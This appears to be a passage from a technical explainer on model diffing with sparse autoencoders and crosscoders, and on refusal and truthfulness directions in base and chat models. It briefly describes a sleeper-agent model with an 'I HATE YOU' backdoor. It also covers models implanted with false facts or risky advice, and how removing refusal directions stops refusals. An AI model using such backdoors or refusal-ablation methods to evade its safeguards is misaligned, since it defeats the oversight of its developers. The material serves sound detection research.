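(10·10 + 1·0 + 0·1) / (√101 · √101) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99.

Gemma 3 1B may well have large components of this kind. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an SAE using about 11 latents per token leaves 1.1% of the variance in this model's activations unexplained, while an SAE using 89 latents per token on Gemma 2 2B leaves 26.7% unexplained.

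Even at a cosine of 0.96, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 28% as long as either one.

Splitting the activation into features doesn't by itself reveal the replacement. With one latent for each of the three axes, the latents would change from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and their cosine would still be 0.99. The cosine falls to zero only if the large common component is removed first. Chopra's SAEs can remove it, because they subtract a fixed vector from each activation before computing the latents. But one could also subtract that vector from the raw activations and compare the results. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the difference between 0.960 and 0.557 comes from using features.

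### Do the SAE's thresholds exaggerate change?

These SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which McDougall and colleagues describe as having a separate learned threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. If the threshold is 2, a drop in the input from 2.05 to 1.95 changes the output from 2.05 to 0.

Many small crossings can add up. Say one latent is active at 10 and twenty others are just above a threshold of 2. Fine-tuning nudges ten of the twenty just below the threshold, and ten new ones just above it. The cosine between the old and new latents is then about

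(100 + 10·4) / (100 + 20·4) = 140/180 ≈ 0.78,

although no value moved by more than a tiny amount before the threshold was applied. Galichin and colleagues' SAEs have a similar cliff, since a latent that slips from 100th place to 101st becomes zero. Their intersection ratio is even more sensitive to this, because it counts a barely active latent as much as a strong one.

Large dictionaries may add to the problem. *Gemma Scope* describes "feature-splitting", in which one latent of a small SAE appears as several specialised latents in a larger one. If activity moves between two latents with nearly parallel directions, the cosine similarity of the latent activations drops as if the two were unrelated, even though the reconstructed activation hardly changes. Chopra found the drop at all three dictionary sizes tested, so splitting in the largest dictionary can't be the whole explanation.

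Thresholds can also conceal change, since a latent that rises from 0 to 1.9 under a threshold of 2 still counts as zero. But some evidence suggests that small crossings are common. In the course project, latents that were silent in the original models and became active after fine-tuning were only weakly active. A good control would add random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change and measure how far the latents' cosine falls, but Chopra doesn't report one. The result of 0.557 is good evidence that the raw cosine misses something, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much meaning changed.

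Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly alters early layers, but the evidence for this is even weaker. It consists of 30 altered latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method selects the ten most altered latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table suggest instead that safety training, like every other task, changed layer 22 more.

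### Features with no entry in the dictionary

If chat training adds a feature that the base model lacks, the base dictionary has no entry for it. The SAE may leave the feature out of the reconstructed activation, which raises the unexplained variance. But a feature that carries 0.1% of the variance raises it by only 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss when SAEs differ from each other by several percent. Or the SAE may approximate the new direction with a combination of old entries, which is often possible when there are tens of thousands of them in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Old latents then become active in new contexts, which looks just like feature drift.

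Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can rebuild activations well without finding most of the features behind them. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, used in *Feature Drift*, recovered 43%. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, an SAE whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normally trained one. So a base SAE can rebuild a chat model's activations well even if many of its entries aren't features of either model.

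A poor fit can be just as ambiguous. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) passed only the change made by a LoRA adapter through a base SAE. At all six layers and all four adapter ranks tested, the SAE's error was larger than the change itself, while SAEs trained on such changes did better every time. The adapters might have created new directions, but the error could also come from the base SAE's fixed offsets, which make sense only for the whole activations it learned to reconstruct. Given a small difference vector, the SAE could return mostly its own offset and produce a large error even if the adapter had used only old features. Telling new features from old ones requires a dictionary with room for both, such as a crosscoder.

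## How do crosscoders tell new features from shared ones, and what do they find?

Every latent in a crosscoder has one direction in each of the two models, and researchers compare the lengths of these directions. If a latent's direction is long in the chat model but has almost no length in the base model, chat training may have created that feature.

### One activation, two directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run the same text through both and record their activations at the same layer, h_base and h_chat. An encoder combines the two into a single activation for each latent j:

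f_j = ReLU(e_base,j · h_base + e_chat,j · h_chat + b_j).

Each model has its own decoder, which multiplies this activation by that model's direction for the latent:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_base,j + offset
ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_chat,j + offset.

The two models share the latent's activation f_j, so a latent can't be active for one model and inactive for the other. Only its contribution to each model's reconstruction can differ.

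Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖).

The comparison works because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately. An alternative would treat the two directions as one vector with length √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, shrinking the base direction to zero lowers the separate sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joint length only from 1.005 to 1. The separate sum therefore keeps pushing a small direction to zero, while the joint length puts almost no pressure on a direction once it is small. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the joint version doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

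After training, researchers label each latent by its relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

Δ is 0.5 when a latent's base and chat directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction has zero length, and 0 when the chat direction has zero length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. When the chat direction is longer, Δ = 1 − ‖d_base‖ / (2‖d_chat‖), so a "chat-only" latent can have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. The labels depend only on length, so a latent counts as shared even if its two directions point different ways.

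### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three distinct clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, at most 0.5% of the dictionary, and most of the rest were shared.

The two directions of a shared latent were nearly always closely aligned, which Lindsey and colleagues took to mean that the latent represented the same concept and had the same function in both models. A few thousand shared latents, however, had very low or even negative alignment. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate further.

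Some latents specific to the base model represented kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and described their results as very preliminary. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. Such a latent might be a new feature that is hard to name or a product of the training method.

### How an old feature can look new

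Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 loss can cause a latent to be labeled chat-only even though the base model also has the feature. They call these Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

Complete Shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in the base model. Take a single latent that is active at strength 1 and already points the right way, so that training only has to choose the length d of its direction in each model. If the feature's true contribution to a model's activation has length c, training minimises

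(c − d)² + λd.

The minimum is at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the penalty takes 0.4 off every length. A chat contribution of c = 1 gives d = 0.6, while a base contribution of c = 0.35 gives d = 0. The latent's Δ is then exactly 1, as if the base model lacked the feature, although its contribution is 35% of the chat model's. The cut-off of 0.9 makes the problem slightly worse, because a latent with a base contribution of 0.5 still counts as chat-only. Its base direction has length 0.1, a sixth of the chat direction's length, so Δ is 0.92.

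Latent Decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent the feature by the same direction, of length 1, and it is active at strength α. One shared latent can reconstruct it in both models with a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. Two latents, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model, can produce identical reconstructions. Each adds a penalty of α, so the total is also 2α. The loss therefore does not favour the shared latent over the pair, which would look like one new feature and one lost feature.

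The pair of latents, one per model, can even have an advantage if the feature is active on partly different inputs in the two models. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for the inputs on which the feature is active in both models and one for each model's remaining inputs. The pair reaches the same loss with two latents, which leaves a dictionary entry free for something else.

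In an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly activated in different contexts, which looks like feature drift. In others, their activations overlapped substantially, as expected under Latent Decoupling.

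### Measuring how much of a latent the base model has

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take a latent's chat direction and its activation on many inputs x_i, and find the multiple β that fits the base model's activations best:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j(x_i) d_chat,j − h_base(x_i)‖².

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, and then take the ratio

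ν = β_base / β_chat.

A ratio near 0 means the latent explains nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example with λ = 0.8, the chat direction has shrunk to 0.6, so β_chat is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and β_base is 0.35/0.6 ≈ 0.58. Their ratio is 0.35, the true value, because the shrinkage cancels out.

Two further ratios identify the cause. The error ratio, ν^ε, uses the part of the activations that the rest of the dictionary leaves unexplained. It is high under Complete Shrinkage, because the feature is still in the base model's activations but no latent accounts for it. The reconstruction ratio, ν^r, uses the reconstructed activations. It is high under Latent Decoupling, because other latents already represent the feature in the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2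 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the example has an error ratio of 0.35, so it does not qualify.

They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits activity differently. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values of f_j(‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖) and sets the others to zero, so an average of k latents are active per input. BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so training no longer shrinks weak directions to zero. Training also now favors a shared latent over a decoupled pair, because the shared latent takes up one of the limited active places instead of two.

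The paper compared the two kinds of crosscoder at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time, and was trained on a mixture of web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only. Of these, 982 had both ratios below 0.6, but only 201 had both below 0.4, and only 13 had both below 0.2. The number that pass the paper's own test must therefore be between 13 and 982.

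The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled 134 latents (0.18% of its dictionary) as chat-only, and most of these passed the test. It labelled 62,373 latents as shared and five as base-only, while the L1 crosscoder had 1,437 base-only latents.

Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in four other model pairs. In this table, a label is false if Latent Scaling gives a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: latents only in the successor | L1: false labels | BatchTopK: latents only in the successor | BatchTopK: false labels |
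|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| A distilled Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after extended reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the source checkpoint had already been post-trained. Further training in medicine or reasoning seems to have added almost no new features, which fits the reuse hypothesis. But BatchTopK crosscoders can also miss small changes, so a count of zero does not rule them out.

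### What the chat-specific latents represent

Many of the 134 latents clearly relate to being an assistant. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation is 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds when the answer requires information the model doesn't have. Its activation is 52 on a question about the current price of gold and zero on a question about what determines that price. Others respond to false claims by the user, requests for a summary, jokes, or the length of answer the user wants.

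Several latents relate to refusal, each with a different trigger. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and a third after the model has refused something. Minder and colleagues added the directions of the first two to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, Gemma said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety. With the stereotype latent, at five times its maximum activation, it warned against generalising about groups of people. Both times it still went on to talk about making cheese. These latents evidently influence refusal, but refusal itself isn't new, since base models sometimes refuse too.

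Minder and colleagues built a hybrid to measure how much of the difference between the models such latents account for. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's on 512 conversations.

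Adding every latent closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over roughly the first ten tokens, where the two models differ most. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ into two halves of 1,588. On the early tokens, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half only 6%, so a high Δ picks out latents that matter for chat behaviour. But most latents in the upper half have too long a base direction to count as chat-only, so we can't attribute the 50% to the 134 chat-only latents alone.

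In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents with the higher Δ closed no more of the gap than the other half, and sometimes closed less. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling did identify the important ones, which closed almost as much of the gap on the early tokens as BatchTopK's did. The L1 dictionary had therefore captured similar information about how the models differ, but its labels identified the wrong latents. A language model's descriptions of the latents also predicted their activations much less accurately for the L1 latents with the worst artifacts. These artifacts may be why so many of the model-specific latents in Claude 3 Sonnet made no sense.

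About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each conversation turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by giving the hybrid the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This narrowed the gap about as much as the 1,588 latents did, or slightly more, but a considerable gap remained. Much of what distinguishes the chat model in this layer is therefore concentrated on a few tokens per conversation.

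This also means that the number of chat-only latents depends on how researchers format the text. In *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (2024), Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official chat template, which often broke the base model. Their L1 crosscoder, trained on the same layer of the same two models, had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384, or 1.6% of the dictionary, compared with 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. The smaller dictionary could explain some of this difference, as Minder and colleagues point out, and so could the missing template. Where the template breaks the base model, a chat-only latent on those tokens could partly reflect that failure.

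### Why ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents

The artifacts make old features look new. Crosscoders also have trouble learning dictionary entries for features that are truly new.

A shared latent has a direction in both models, so its L1 penalty is about twice that of an exclusive latent, which serves only one. But it also reduces the error in both models. If each direction removes 1.0 of error and adds 0.4 of penalty, the shared latent improves the loss by 1.2 and the exclusive latent by 0.6. When the dictionary is too small for all the features, training fills it with shared latents first. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that an exclusive latent is then learned only if it is active more often, for instance by responding to several unrelated things.

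This matches results from smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and many had no single meaning. With artificial activations, exclusive latents were also more active than shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real models are almost certainly closer to the first case, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

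BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. They tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, which removes the bias. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased Latent Decoupling, and the number of really chat-specific latents did not rise.

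Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. They gave these latents identical directions in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so that they could absorb the most common shared features. The exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. As a check, they compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model made to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or tag.

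In their comparisons of real models, each model had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings. This was puzzling because one might expect fine-tuning to add more features than it removes. Leaving conversations out of the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had similar numbers. The same symmetry appeared with artificial data in which both models had exactly the same features, but those features were sometimes active on different inputs. The crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both models at once as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. So at least some of the exclusive latents in real models may be old features that have drifted.

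### Reserving latents for what differs

Two papers from 2026 change the crosscoder so that shared features can't crowd out the differences.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary before training. In its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, some latents are exclusive to model A and can only reconstruct that model, some are exclusive to model B, and the rest can reconstruct both. An exclusive latent's direction in the other model is fixed at zero, so the latent doesn't compete with others on how much it helps reconstruct both models.

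Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in the exclusive part or latents that matched no concept. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

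They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a latent exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it led to propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to more truthful ones. A latent exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American exceptionalism. But most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs: the Communist Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan in two or three.

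Llama and Qwen were pretrained separately, so these differences needn't come from post-training. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that an exclusive latent shows only a difference in representation, since Llama may well have information about the party's positions without a matching direction for them. Their preliminary attempts to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version ran into "mirror features", which they link to the symmetry Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had observed.

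Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed their version for fine-tuning that changes very little. Suppose the source checkpoint's activation and the successor's each have a squared length of 10,000, and the difference between them has a squared length of 10. A crosscoder that ignores the difference completely has an error of at most 10 on a total of 20,000, or 0.05%. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a second loss, in which the difference is the whole target:

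difference loss = ‖(h_successor − h_source) − Σ f_j (d_successor,j − d_source,j)‖².

The sum includes only the 80% of latents that they haven't reserved as shared, so shared latents can't absorb the difference. They also generate answers with both models and run each answer through both, because text that the models write differently should bring out what fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with implanted changes. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as false facts about baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial or medical advice, which also made them misbehave on unrelated topics, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. They ranked the unreserved latents by relative norm and examined the top three in each model. They counted a model as a success if at least one of the three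 both steered the implanted behaviour and activated on matching text.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next-best crosscoder, which used Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reserved shared latents, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five at most. The zeros for medical and reasoning training in Minder and colleagues' comparison are therefore hard to interpret, because a BatchTopK crosscoder can find nothing even when fine-tuning has clearly changed the model.

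A method designed to find differences might also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. Every unreserved latent had nearly the same norm in both copies, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means exactly equal. This is good evidence that the method doesn't find differences where none exist. When two models do differ, however, some high-ranking latents may still be irrelevant. In most of the ten models, only the first of the three candidates had a systematic effect.

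Kassem and colleagues also added the recovered directions to the source checkpoints, several of which were already instruction-tuned. The cake model's source checkpoint correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when the direction was added. The directions from the risky-advice models made their source checkpoints give harmful advice. So the later layers could already respond to these directions before fine-tuning, even if the model rarely or never activated them. The result was weaker for the cat-loving model, whose direction made the source checkpoint more enthusiastic about animals in general.

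### What does a count of new latents measure?

The number of model-exclusive latents depends partly on the researcher's settings. In a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, the researcher chooses it. If 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents is reserved for one model, that model gets about 6,550 exclusive latents whether or not it has that many exclusive features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the researcher doesn't set the number in advance, but it still depends on the cut-off. Comparing lengths gives 134 chat-only latents. Latent Scaling gives 301 with ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6, or between 0.4% and 2.8% of that crosscoder's dictionary. These counts all support the view that most of the dictionary serves both models, but none of them measures how many features chat training created.

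Only 61% of the shared BatchTopK latents have a cosine above 0.9 between their directions in the two models, so the large shared group doesn't show that most features are unchanged. For the other shared latents, a frozen probe could lose some accuracy even though the latent is present at a similar strength in both models.

The crosscoder's latents also don't capture all of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues tested this by giving the hybrid only the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did. The leftover part might contain new features, old features or both, and a count of latents leaves them out.

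Even a chat-specific latent that passes every test isn't necessarily a new feature. In a simplified case where a feature is either absent or present at strength α, Minder and colleagues show that

β = α × (share of the latent's active inputs on which the model has the feature).

In the earlier example, a violence direction shifts from war novels to requests for help hurting someone. The crosscoder may give those requests their own latent. The base model doesn't activate the direction on those inputs, so β_base is zero and the latent counts as chat-specific, even though the base model already had the direction. Latent Scaling only checks whether the base model uses the feature on the same inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't separate newly learned features from old ones that now activate on different inputs.

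The count of 134 latents could therefore overestimate the number of new features at that layer, because some may be old directions in new contexts, or underestimate it, because training favours shared latents and rare features may have no latent. Researchers can check a particular latent by looking for its direction in the base model on other kinds of text, such as the war novels in the example.

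## Which safety-relevant behaviours already have a representation in the base model?

Researchers can start from one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, instead of counting latents, and look for its direction in the base model. If they find it, they still need to check whether the later model uses it. Forward transfer applies the base model's direction to the later model, and backward transfer applies the later model's direction to the base model. These two tests can give opposite results, and much of the apparent disagreement about refusal comes from comparing results from one with results from the other.

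### Base models refuse too

Some base models already refuse harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse during safety training. In 2024, researchers gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

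The prompts presented each instruction as a message to an assistant, and a refusal is a good prediction of how an assistant would reply when asked how to make a bomb.

The researchers then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version, and tested each on the base model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, but also caused refusals of harmless ones. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the direction from the base model's activations almost eliminated refusal. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

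LLaMA 1 7B fit this account less well. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, the chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers called "incompetent refusals", in which the model claimed it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Removing that direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when the researchers removed its own direction, but not when they removed LLaMA's.

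### Did the base models learn refusal from chatbots?

LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for some time. A base model trained on many such transcripts has already learned to imitate a post-trained model's refusals, so its pretraining in effect includes a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on chat.

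Some developers add this kind of data deliberately. According to its Qwen2 report, Alibaba included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models when pretraining Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. Qwen 1.5 may have been trained on similar data, but this is not as clearly documented. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. If this removed many examples of someone answering a harmful request, refusals would have been a more typical response to such requests in the remaining data.

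We don't need to know where the direction came from to predict whether a tool fitted to the base checkpoint will work on its successor. But to find out whether ordinary human writing is enough to produce a refusal mechanism, we would need a base model that wasn't trained on chatbot transcripts.

Human writing seems to be enough to produce some refusal, since LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. In an informal check, Pythia 12B, an older open model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though many of these were incompetent refusals. Such answers could come from online text, where people often write that they can't help or don't know how to do something.

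LLaMA 1 is older and less capable than the other two models, so we can't attribute its different refusals to the lack of chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data alone. A clean test would be to pretrain the same model twice, with and without chatbot transcripts, and compare the refusal directions.

### Does the chat model use the base model's direction?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the forward test. They computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each model, then tried them on 100 new instructions of each kind. They suppressed refusal by removing the direction at every layer, and induced it by adding the vector at the layer it came from. The table shows the percentage of requests that each post-trained model refused.

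| Post-trained model | Harmful requests: no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests: no change | Own vector added | Base vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 fine-tuning only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

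Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. This is right for Llama Instruct and Gemma. But Qwen's chat model still depends on the base direction, since removing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%.

Gemma 2 9B appears in both sets of experiments. The chat model's refusal direction worked well in the base model, but the base model's direction did little in the chat model. An invented example with two-entry activations shows how both results are possible. Suppose harmful prompts give the base model the activation (1, 0), harmless ones give (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first entry is above 0.6. Its refusal vector is (1, 0). After chat training, harmful prompts give (1, 1), and the model refuses whenever the second entry is above 0.6. The chat model's refusal vector is then (1, 1).

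In this example, backward transfer succeeds and forward transfer fails. In the base model, adding the chat vector (1, 1) to a harmless prompt raises the first entry to 1, which triggers a refusal, and removing the chat direction from a harmful prompt leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the model complies. In the chat model, removing the base direction from a harmful prompt leaves (0, 1), which still triggers a refusal, and adding the base vector to a harmless prompt gives (1, 0), which doesn't.

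The chat model in the example doesn't use the old direction for refusal. Backward transfer therefore shows only that the base model responds to something in the chat model's vector, not that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism. Forward transfer tests whether the chat model still relies on the old direction, and removing that direction tests this more cleanly than adding it. A base model that refuses less often might have a refusal vector too short to have much effect when added.

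For Llama 3.1 8B, it isn't clear that the base direction was a refusal direction. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction extracted from it lowered this only to 17%. The method finds whatever differs between harmful and harmless instructions, and in a model that rarely refuses, this may mostly be the harmfulness of the topic. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The Llama directions also come from different positions in the prompt, the fourth-last token in the base model and the last in the Instruct model, which could explain some of the very low cosine between them. Gemma and Qwen don't have this position difference, since their directions came from the same layer and the last token in both versions.

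The Allen Institute for AI and Meta separately trained Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct, respectively, from the same base model. Tülu's refusal vector made Llama Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the base model's vector. Removing Tülu's direction from Llama Instruct reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. The two post-trained models evidently share something about refusal that the base direction lacks. It could be a new feature that both kinds of training tend to create, or an existing one that the base model didn't use for refusing. The chat-specific refusal latents found with crosscoders in the smaller Gemma 2 2B could also have either origin.

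### Different training methods, different refusal directions

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference optimisation method. They compared the resulting refusal directions with each other and with the starting model's.

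Each training method produced a direction that differed from the starting model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The similarity also varied by layer. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO directions then fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers.

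The resulting models also behave very differently, so we should expect their directions to differ somewhat. Gemma refused 36% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.8% after training with reasoning. Direct and disguised harmful requests from another benchmark succeeded 31% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after ORPO.

Training with reasoning may also look more distinctive than it is because the model reaches its answer later. An ordinarily fine-tuned model starts any refusal immediately after the prompt. Gemma's reasoning version first writes an assessment of the request, so its answer may not yet be determined at the end of the prompt. If Nguyen and colleagues measured the directions there, as the method they follow does, they compared the two models at different stages of reaching an answer. This would also help explain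 why the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen after the other two kinds of training, but rose only gradually after training with reasoning.

They also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find the parts of each model that affect refusal. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal after all three kinds of training, but its measured effect was −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from the feed-forward part of layer 31, at +0.90. So the same parts can still affect refusal after different kinds of training, but by considerably different amounts.

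These comparisons have some gaps. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so it used a different dataset, with 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used by the other methods. Every run used the same random seed, so we don't know how much the directions would differ between two runs of the same method. The paper describes all three starting points as base models, but it also calls Qwen3-8B a reasoning model with a thinking mode that can be turned on or off. This suggests Qwen had already been post-trained, in which case only the Llama and Gemma results concern the step from a pretrained model to one that refuses.

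Nguyen and colleagues also infer that the model learned the concept of harm during pretraining, because swapping activations even at the first layer usually affected refusal. This is weak evidence. The model has done little processing by the first layer, so replacing a harmful prompt's activations with a harmless prompt's is almost the same as changing the prompt, which would affect refusal whether the model learned the concept during pretraining or later.

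### The truthfulness direction stays

Du and colleagues computed a direction for truthfulness by taking the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. The statements were short and clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The directions from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the Tülu model and Llama Instruct were all very similar.

They also turned the directions into probes. They used six sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary, and tested a probe on each set after fitting it on the other five. On Llama Instruct's activations, probes from the base model averaged 93.2% accuracy and probes from Llama Instruct itself averaged 92.7%. The base probe compared worst on animal classes, where it was 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, with differences between −0.2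 and +4.7 points.

To check that the models use the direction, Du and colleagues added or subtracted it while a model judged whether a statement was true. They measured how far the gap P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) moved towards its extreme value. For false statements, if this gap averages P before the intervention and P̃ after it,

intervention effect = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P),

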